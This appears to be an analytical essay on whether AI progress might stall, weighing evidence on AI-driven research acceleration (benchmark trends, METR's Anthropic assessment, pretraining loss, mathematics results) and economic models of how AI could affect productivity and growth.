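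Their method can handle any number of loops. It uses a table to record how strongly each stock, such as software, chips or data, affects the growth of every other stock. Growth accelerates if the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined effect, is above 1. Several weak loops can therefore cause an acceleration together even if none could alone. The loops through chips and factories are slower than the software loop because construction takes years, but they matter more for a plateau lasting decades.

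### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the software loop directly. They multiply three numbers: the returns to research, the rise in research effort for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the number of ECI points a model gains when its software becomes 2.7 times as efficient. They estimate the returns to research at 1 and the gain at 6.5 points. The product is then above 1 if each point raises research effort by more than about 15 percent (1 / 6.5).

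AI has probably not reached that threshold. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported that a more recent model made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At 15 percent per point, they would have been more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. If the true figure were twofold, the gain would be 4.4 percent per point.

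The result also depends on other numbers. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the returns to research would roughly double and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent. If the fourfold gain were real, the loop would then already be strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues also expect each point to add more to research as models improve, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

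The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If the threshold is 15 percent, that implies a gain of only 1.5 to 3 percent per point. He argues that real research is much harder than the benchmarks on which AI excels, that gains on those benchmarks bring sharply diminishing benefits, and that developers need exponentially more resources to maintain the current pace of progress. AI may therefore have to keep improving at research just to prevent a slowdown.

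Naam's strongest point is that a large rise in a company's use of AI may add little to its progress. But his estimate describes a loop in which people still do essential parts of the research, and the loop's strength could change abruptly when AI takes over the last of those parts. If every task is essential, automating 99 percent of research instead of 90 percent lets people complete ten times as much research. Naam says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change his mind. He also expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology, so his argument gives little reason to expect AI to stall.

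Ege Erdil, who led Epoch AI's work on idea production, argued in 2025 that AI research is not much easier to automate than other remote work, because it involves many messy tasks besides writing code. He also expected shortages of data and experimental compute to stop a feedback loop based on software alone. He gave a 10 percent chance that, within a decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the world's AI compute no more than doubled.

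Events have weakened Erdil's claim about automation more than his claim about compute. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, while people still do most of the work in many other remote jobs. But writing code is only part of research, and no one yet has a good estimate of how far AI labour can replace experiments. Erdil did not consider his arguments very strong, and thought an explosion was about as likely as not if they failed. He also expected explosive growth eventually, once AI had automated much of the economy and could expand the supply of chips and data as well as software.

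Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways a software loop could start and then fade. First, AI may improve only some of the necessary algorithms. If two steps each use half the compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute one of them needs, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Second, AI could keep getting better at improving its own software but remain short of transformative because it doesn't get much better at the broader work that drives the economy.

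A stall is most likely if better algorithms are useless without larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which AI capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If T stops growing, capability can't rise above T², even if AIs doing research keep discovering better algorithms. Those AIs could then prevent a stall only by designing better chips or by earning enough money for their developers to buy more chips.

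## How fast AI progress is now, and what is driving it

By most published measures, AI was improving faster in late 2026 than two years earlier, so a stall has not begun. How soon one could begin depends on what caused the speed-up. Some possible causes would run out within a year or two, but the growing share of AI research done by AI could keep progress fast for much longer.

### Benchmark scores

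On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found a trend of 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 points a year for reasoning models. It fitted straight lines through the models that had the highest score when they came out. These were ten models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and 13 reasoning models, released between September 2024 and June 2026.

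The reasoning trend projected a score of 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90 percent range of 164.5 to 174.1. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. These scores are about six points above the trend, which is equivalent to about five months of progress. About one in twenty new leading models should score above the range by chance, so the scores suggest that the trend has steepened but don't establish it.

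The earlier change of pace is much better supported. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress was two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for non-reasoning models on three of the measures: an index of mathematics tests, the ECI, and the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. It showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

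### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Benchmark scores don't show what made the models better. To find out, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.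 Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI, Anthropic's progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. People still do essential parts of the work. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life".

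Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Of these, the bottlenecks matter most for the likelihood of a stall. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to trust METR on this.

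Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August, the public version of an Anthropic document said that AI had sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two, and that METR derived a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

Anthropic's engineers, who now rely heavily on AI, contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, though the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents more than double what each researcher achieves. Tom's Hardware reports that in a recurring test of how much models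 can speed up training code, Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. The starting code must leave plenty of room for improvement, because nobody could speed up an already efficient training run 52-fold.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next piece of text now rises by 17 percent a year (e^0.156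 ≈ 1.17), up from 2 percent. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

The size of the break is uncertain. Other ways of fitting the same data make the recent fall four to ten times as fast, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). OpenAI also has little text to test on, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can alter the loss.

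In December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's own curve (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. The two companies tested their models on different text, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Because both curves bend the same way, a measurement error at OpenAI is less likely to explain the faster fall in its loss.

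Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. In the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, loss barely changed, which on its own would suggest a stall, but OpenAI's score on the ECI rose by 27 points. The main reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149.

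Loss fell suddenly in early 2026, but METR sees no matching break in the ECI. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning, and that this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat. On this hypothesis, OpenAI may have relied on that skill until 2025 and on better pretraining since. If the researchers are right, developers have two partly separate ways to improve their models, so progress would stall only if both failed.

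### Choosing experiments and solving problems

How well AI models choose experiments affects whether a shortage of compute would stop AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that it started at about 0.3 times that of the top human attempts.

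A company short of chips gains as much from using them 2.3 times as efficiently as from having 2.3 times as many for the same experiments. This is some evidence that AI labour can partly replace compute, which Whitfill and Wu could not establish from company budgets. But efficiency can't keep doubling every three months, because some questions need a minimum amount of compute however well a researcher plans. The eight tasks also can't show whether the skill carries over to the largest training runs, where Josephson's evidence suggests that the most valuable improvements take a lot of compute to find.

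In mathematics the change has been more sudden. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. It counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved, by mathematicians or AI systems, in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The rate has therefore risen at least 68-fold, from less than one problem a year to the equivalent of 64.

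Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. These data don't support the idea that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a computer can search for, while people supply the deeper proofs.

### Could the speed-up be temporary?

Several explanations for the speed-up imply that progress will soon slow again. They could all be true, and data from 2027 could test each one.

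OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests that the company then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. That would make loss fall sharply without any help from AI systems doing research. This account fits the years before 2026, when OpenAI's loss stayed flat while Anthropic's kept falling. But it can't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026.

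The next few models should show why OpenAI's loss has recently been falling faster. It has fallen by an average of about 0.05 a year over the four years since GPT-3.5. If the company has merely caught up, the loss should fall at roughly that rate from now on. If it keeps falling by 0.15 a year or more, something else is contributing. Loss curves from Google and other developers would also be useful evidence, since there is no reason to expect them to show a break in the same month as OpenAI's.

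The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that progress at each leading company sped up only once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI's sped up in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. If so, the speed-up that METR measured might have come from Anthropic adopting large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI, rather than from the coding agents credited with it.

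As a rough check, the table shows the points gained per year on Epoch AI's scores before and after a dividing date in late 2025. The calculation uses only the first and last model in each period and counts GPT-6.2 Astra as 174.

| Models | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all (Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet 4.5, Fable 5.2) | 13 | 24 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic, Opus only (3, 4.1, 5) | 12.5 | 18 | 1.4 |
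| OpenAI (o1-mini, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-6.2 Astra) | 15 | 20 | 1.4 |

OpenAI's progress seems to have sped up a second time, long after the company introduced reasoning, which nostalgebraist's account does not predict. But the evidence is weak, because each score could be off by about three points and the OpenAI figure depends heavily on a single recent model. Another year of releases would show whether OpenAI's pace has changed.

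A related argument applies to every developer. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay published early in 2026, notes that time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of compute. A company that uses 1 percent of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold a year for two years. After that, the amount can grow only as fast as the company's total compute. The scores from November 2026 do not show this slowdown yet, but the predicted period has another year left.

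Anthropic's Mythos models belong to a larger class than its Opus models. If moving up a class gave a one-time boost, a straight line fitted to the scores would make it look like faster progress. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos fits well if the slope after it is also 1.63 times the earlier one. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a jump alone fits the public models, but the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out.

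The Opus row in the table supports the same conclusion. Comparing only Opus models removes most of the effect of moving to a larger class, and their progress still sped up 1.4-fold. Larger models may therefore account for about half of Anthropic's extra speed, and faster progress at a given size for the rest. Developers could settle this by publishing how much compute they used to train each model.

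**AI progress has sped up mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically.** But in March 2026 METR reported that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compares the length of task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, as implied by benchmarks, with the length that OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. For the same models, benchmarks gave lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model of September 2026, he extrapolates 26.7 hours from benchmarks. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's figure must be about 12 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on benchmarks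 implied.

Naam shows that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work, but AI could still be improving quickly from a low level. His growth figures cover only four months at one company. As he acknowledges, the success rate could also be low because some real tasks are impossible for anyone. And AI has improved at some loosely defined work. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose from 26 percent to 76 percent in the six months to May 2026. The most useful evidence would be several years of results from ordinary work, with people judging the quality. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring this is becoming harder, even for specialists.

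None of these explanations predicts a stall. If all of the recent acceleration disappeared, the ECI would return to rising by 14 points a year. If the effect of reasoning training also wore off, it would rise by about 6 points a year. At that rate, AI would still improve as much in eight years as it did between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2.

The present pace is weaker evidence about the 2030s, when money and chips will limit the growth of training compute, but it affects how capable AI will be by then. At 14 points a year, the best models will gain another 70 to 84 points in the five or six years before a single training run would cost one percent of world output, compared with the 48 points they gained between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2. A stall that began then would therefore be much more likely to come after transformative AI than one that began today.

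### More research or more productive research

AI progress can be fast even while ideas are getting harder to find. As with computer chips, steady progress in AI has taken ever more research. On Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's research effort grew a little more than threefold a year between 2022 and 2025. The ECI rose by a steady 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026. If leading developers' research effort grew at OpenAI's rate over that period, it rose about sevenfold, and each unit of effort produced about one-seventh as many points at the end as at the start.

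The comparison depends on the ECI's scale, since a point near 160 may represent a larger advance than a point near 130. Cunningham and colleagues also expect later points to help researchers more. Still, the steady rise in the ECI is not evidence that research productivity has held up.

Whether research productivity is falling at Anthropic depends on how one counts the work that AI does. If Anthropic runs thousands of AI agents and counts them as researchers, its research effort has risen enormously, and its research productivity could have fallen steeply even if progress is twice as fast. If only people count, each researcher is achieving more. Bloom and colleagues' method is closer to the first approach, because it counts all research spending, including the cost of running AI. Applying it would require Anthropic's spending on AI agents and its estimates of algorithmic progress, but the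 company removed those estimates from METR's report.

TasteVal is clearer evidence of higher productivity, since it measures how much researchers learn from a fixed amount of compute. But it counts only the compute used to run experiments, and a model that saves compute on experiments may use a great deal of compute to choose them.

The strongest evidence that research productivity has risen comes from mathematics. The number of mathematicians has hardly changed, so the number of famous problems solved per mathematician has risen at least as steeply as the total. Including the cost of AI probably doesn't reverse this. If solving one problem took $1 million of computing, that would equal five years of one researcher's work under Bloom and colleagues' method, assuming a salary of $200,000. Many of these problems had occupied mathematicians for decades.

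This may be a one-time gain, however, because AI is working through a stock of problems built up over a century or more, and it will presumably solve the ones best suited to it first. At the present rate, the other 68 problems on the list would last just over a year, so the count of new solutions must soon fall whatever happens to research productivity. The cost of each solution is a better guide. If it rises steeply as AI reaches the remaining problems, mathematics will look like cancer research, which became more productive for a decade and then less so. If costs stay flat, and AI also makes progress on questions mathematicians have only just posed, the gain is more likely to last.

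Mathematics is also unusual because a proof needs no laboratory. AI can suggest better trials of crops and medicines, and TasteVal gives some reason to expect that it will. But researchers who choose better trials still have to wait for the results.

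## Why fast AI progress may still leave economic growth slow

The rapid AI progress of 2026 has barely shown up in American productivity figures. Productivity could catch up within a few years as firms learn to use the technology, or lag for decades if the work AI does well is not the work that limits how much the economy can produce.

### Productivity since 2020

Output per hour has grown faster since 2023 than it did during the long slump before. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) gives these average annual growth rates for American business, in percent.

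| Period | Output per hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 2005–22 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

Total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for only 0.2 points of the 1-point improvement after 2022. Most of the rest came from more capital per worker and higher utilisation (firms running their existing staff and machines harder). Utilisation can't keep rising for long. The pattern across industries also doesn't suggest that AI caused the improvement. Professional services, information, finance and education use AI most, but Li finds that only professional services contributed more to productivity growth than before the pandemic.

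The latest productivity figures are mixed. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series, adjusted for utilisation, fell 0.42 percent in the year to mid-2026. A single year is weak evidence, because the annualised quarterly rate swung from 2.35 percent to −2.19 percent within that year. Data centres may also depress the measure for a while, since statisticians count them as capital once they are running, even if customers have not yet learned to use them well. Output per hour grew at an annualised 3.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), and by 2.1 percent over the full year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

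Economists credit AI with very little of this growth. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, calculates that output per hour has risen by 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019. He thinks AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total, as 冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*. That would be roughly one-thirtieth of the 14 percent or so by which output per hour rose over those six and a half years. Federal Reserve staff reach a similar view. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity so far and attributes the recent pickup mostly to factors that predate generative AI. The staff still think large and lasting effects are likely.

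Even the pickup in U.S. productivity growth may be partly a measurement error. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* warns that official employment benchmarks leave out unauthorised immigrants. If this leads statisticians to count too few hours, they overstate output per hour.

The economy could still be in the early stages of a boom. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy has entered a period of fast productivity growth. For the end of 2025, the estimate was 57 percent based on output per hour but only 21 percent based on total factor productivity (TFP). When the economists reran the model using only data up to 1997, the result was also inconclusive, although the computer boom had already begun.

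Total GDP is a worse guide than productivity, because it rises when companies build data centres even if nobody benefits from the AI inside them. But in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Furman uses the Federal Reserve's model to estimate that the construction boom has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, since the country imports most of the equipment. Including the effect of rising share prices brings the total to 0.6 percent. If both reversed, the economy would lose about as much, but faster. A crash in AI investment would hurt, but on this estimate it could not by itself cause decades of stagnation. Countries that make the hardware have more at stake. According to Stan's *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%* (2026), the head of the International Monetary Fund credits AI spending with holding global growth near 3 percent and sees Asian manufacturers gaining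 most.

### One formula, two forecasts

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise American TFP by less than 1 percent in ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got a figure ten times as high. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out both calculations:

TFP gain = share of GDP from tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks worth automating × average cost saving × labour's share of value added

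| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

With Acemoglu's figures, firms use AI for 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks (0.20 × 0.23). They save 27 percent of labour costs on those tasks, and labour is a little over half of all costs, so the total cost of the tasks falls by about 14 percent. This lowers costs across the whole economy by 0.66 percent. Aghion and Bunel are more optimistic about every input, and together the differences make their estimate a little over 10 times as large (3.0 × 2.2 × 1.5 × 1.07).

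This gap is wide enough to separate stagnation from normal growth. When TFP rises, firms also invest more, so in the long run output per person rises by about one and a half times as much. Acemoglu's forecast would then add about 0.1 points a year to growth, and Aghion and Bunel's about 1 point. Added to the 0.80 percent that Gordon forecast for the United States, the totals are 0.9 and 1.8 percent. (Gordon already allowed for some benefit from AI, so the second total may be slightly too high.)

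Acemoglu's inputs look low now. He chose them when the best models could not yet do long tasks on their own, and AI can affect more than 20 percent of work today. But whether a task is worth automating also depends on factors other than the model's quality, such as how hard it is to reorganise a firm around AI.

The formula also leaves out some ways AI could raise growth, such as new products and faster research, because it counts only savings on existing work. In a survey of American executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026, *AI, Productivity, and Work*) found that the benefits so far seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, not from lower costs. The executives also believed that AI had raised productivity by more than their firms' figures showed.

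The formula, however, gives only a one-time gain, which matters more for the long run. Once firms have automated every task worth automating, growth returns to its previous rate unless AI improves enough to take on more tasks. Even if firms could profitably use AI for every task in the economy, Aghion and Bunel's other inputs would give a total gain of 23 percent (0.40 × 0.57), or about 2 percent a year for a decade.

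### Weak links

The formula treats each task's contribution separately, but most production needs many tasks together. Suppose a firm has 100 workers, and each house it builds takes one year of a designer's work and one year of a builder's. It completes 50 houses a year. If AI makes design ten times as fast and the spare designers become builders, a house takes 1.1 years of work and the firm completes about 91 a year. Making design a hundred times as fast raises the total to about 99, and even instant design couldn't raise it above 100, because each house would still need a year of a builder's work.

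Construction limits the firm's output however good the design software gets. Design also shrinks as a share of the firm's labour costs, from 50 percent to 9 percent and then to 1 percent. The better AI becomes at a task, the less the economy spends on that task and the less any further improvement is worth. The economist William Baumol described the same shift in spending towards work that machines don't improve. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion and two co-authors, the source of the feedback conditions discussed earlier, applied his idea to AI and showed that growth can stay steady even when machines do almost everything.

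Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this for the American economy. They let tasks replace each other to a limited extent, with an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.3 (the house example has a σ of zero). If AI did tasks worth a share s of GDP infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so infinitely good AI programmers would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. Cognitive work, meaning anything a person can do remotely on a computer, is about a third of GDP. Doing all of it infinitely well would raise GDP by about 19 percent (Jones and Tonetti give 18 percent).

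The result is sensitive to σ. If σ is 0.5, perfect cognitive AI would raise GDP by 50 percent, but if it is 0.75, GDP would more than triple. The main evidence for a low value comes from studies of how easily machines replace workers. Their estimates, which put an upper limit on σ, range from about 0.3 to 0.7. Income from computers also suggests a low value. If σ is low, the share of income that goes to the owners of computers should fall as chips improve. Chips have improved enormously since the 1970s, and that share has fallen in America from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent.

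The estimate of a 19 percent gain assumes that nothing else changes, which is a strong assumption. In the house example, the whole gain came from designers who became builders. If displaced office workers and new investment raised the output of all other tasks by half, perfect cognitive AI would raise GDP by 79 percent instead of 19 (1.19 × 1.5 ≈ 1.79). Over 20 years, the larger gain would add 2.9 percentage points a year to growth, and the smaller one 0.9. Provided that AI really does take over cognitive work, weak links are therefore a good reason to doubt that growth will explode but a poor reason to expect stagnation.

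Jones and Tonetti also estimate that American business would have lost at least 87 percent of its total factor productivity growth since 1950 if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any new tasks. This suggests that AI that keeps getting better at mathematics and programming will soon stop adding much to growth unless it also spreads to other work. But to measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in each period, and the result almost disappears if the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate.

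The simulated growth rates depend heavily on how fast machines improve. If machines keep improving at the rate seen across American business, growth rises from 2 percent today to only 2.5 percent in 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The fast case starts at 4.2 percent growth, well above anything in recent data. The slow case is also questionable because it assumes that the population grows by 1 percent a year indefinitely, far faster than demographers expect.

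### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

Many people in the AI industry expect much faster economic growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline, but stress that this is not a forecast.

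One recommended approach is to start with how rich people will be and work back to a growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year (2^(1/15) ≈ 1.047). One that grows by 16.6 percent a year becomes 10 times as large in 15 years and 100 times as large in 30. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, the economy must grow by 6.1 percent a year for the next ten to double within 15 years.

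They accept that textbook growth models allow an explosion. But they think this requires five things to be true at once:

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy. At present, as Baslandze and colleagues found, most firms have adopted AI but use it only lightly.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI produces. They won't if they mostly want things that depend on messy physical jobs, human contact or scarce inputs such as land.
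3. Someone can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-assisted cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research and makes technology itself improve explosively.

The second condition is the weak-link argument from the buyer's side. The third, which is less familiar, concerns demand. If AI pushed down wages and most of the income went to a few owners who saved it, people might not buy as much as the machines could make. Governments could offset much of this with taxes and transfers, so it seems a smaller obstacle than the first two.

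Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They could win easily even if their estimate of 4 to 5 percent growth is too high or too low.

Frey expects even less, because people must check what AI produces. In a large study of customer support, where mistakes are easy to spot, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent. In a trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 percent longer with AI. Models have improved a great deal since, and they can increasingly check AI output. But where the law holds a person responsible for the result, as in medicine or auditing, the need for human checking could limit productivity gains for much longer.

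### How fast machines would have to take over

The best reply to Moll and Imas is that growth could explode long before automation is complete. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, a simulation of the whole economy produces growth above 20 percent a year once AI has automated about 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The result surprised the researchers, and it suggests that a few jobs that are hard to automate would not be enough to keep growth low.

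History seems to contradict this. By Jones and Tonetti's estimate, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, and growth never took off. The difference is speed. In their model, when labour's share of income is steady, growth in output per person is roughly

0.5% + x / (1 − σ)

where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year and 0.5 percent is the rate at which people get better at their own work. (Other influences currently subtract about 0.6 points, but the model assumes they fade.) With σ at 0.3, machines would have to take over about 6.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year for growth to reach 10 percent. The historical rate is about 1.7 percent. Growth of 4.5 percent needs 2.8 percent.

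So the two sides mostly disagree about whether AI can make automation four times as fast. AI can copy a new skill to every computer in the world in a day, far faster than any tractor or machine tool could spread. But firms still have to reorganise, regulators have to approve its use, and someone has to build the robots that physical work needs. The evidence from firms so far favours Moll and Imas, although it mostly describes AI that could not yet work alone for long.

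Under the same equation, if an AI stall slowed the takeover of new tasks to just 0.2 percent a year, economic growth would fall to Gordon's 0.8 percent.

### Forecasts that assume AI keeps advancing

Most forecasts mix the question of how good AI will get with the question of what that will do to the economy. The forecasts below start from an assumption about how good AI will get. Two of them come from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of a company with an interest in the answer.

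| Source | Assumption about AI | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | AI affects a fifth of tasks by 2030, and firms use it in a fifth of cases | Under 0.5 points faster by 2030 |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow | Machines improve as in the past | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Moll and Imas | Capabilities keep exploding | 4–5% a year over 10–15 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast | All machines improve as computers have | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
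| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 | 15% a year by 2030 |

Furman's best guess is that growth in output per hour will rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, well below the 10 percent some in Silicon Valley hope for. Korinek and colleagues surveyed American adults and found that their views varied widely, but the median answers matched a scenario between the modest and extreme ones.

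Economists disagree far more about how much AI will speed up growth than about whether it will. For AI to advance quickly while the economy stagnates for decades, its effect on growth would have to stay near the bottom of this range, and the rest of the economy would have to be as weak as Gordon expects. If AI added half a percentage point to growth of 0.8 percent, the total would still be only 1.3 percent. This combination is possible, but it becomes harder to sustain as AI becomes able to do more kinds of work.

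### Weak productivity as a sign of an AI stall

Weak productivity in 2026 is poor evidence that AI is about to stop improving, because the figures mostly reflect how firms use older models. According to Furman, perhaps 10 percent of firms have worked out how to get large gains from AI. Most have not adopted it seriously, and some have become less productive while their staff experiment.

A stall in AI progress might also take years to affect the economy. Furman thinks the economy uses only a small fraction of what existing models can do, so productivity could rise in the meantime. An economic boom in the 2030s would therefore not prove that AI was still improving.

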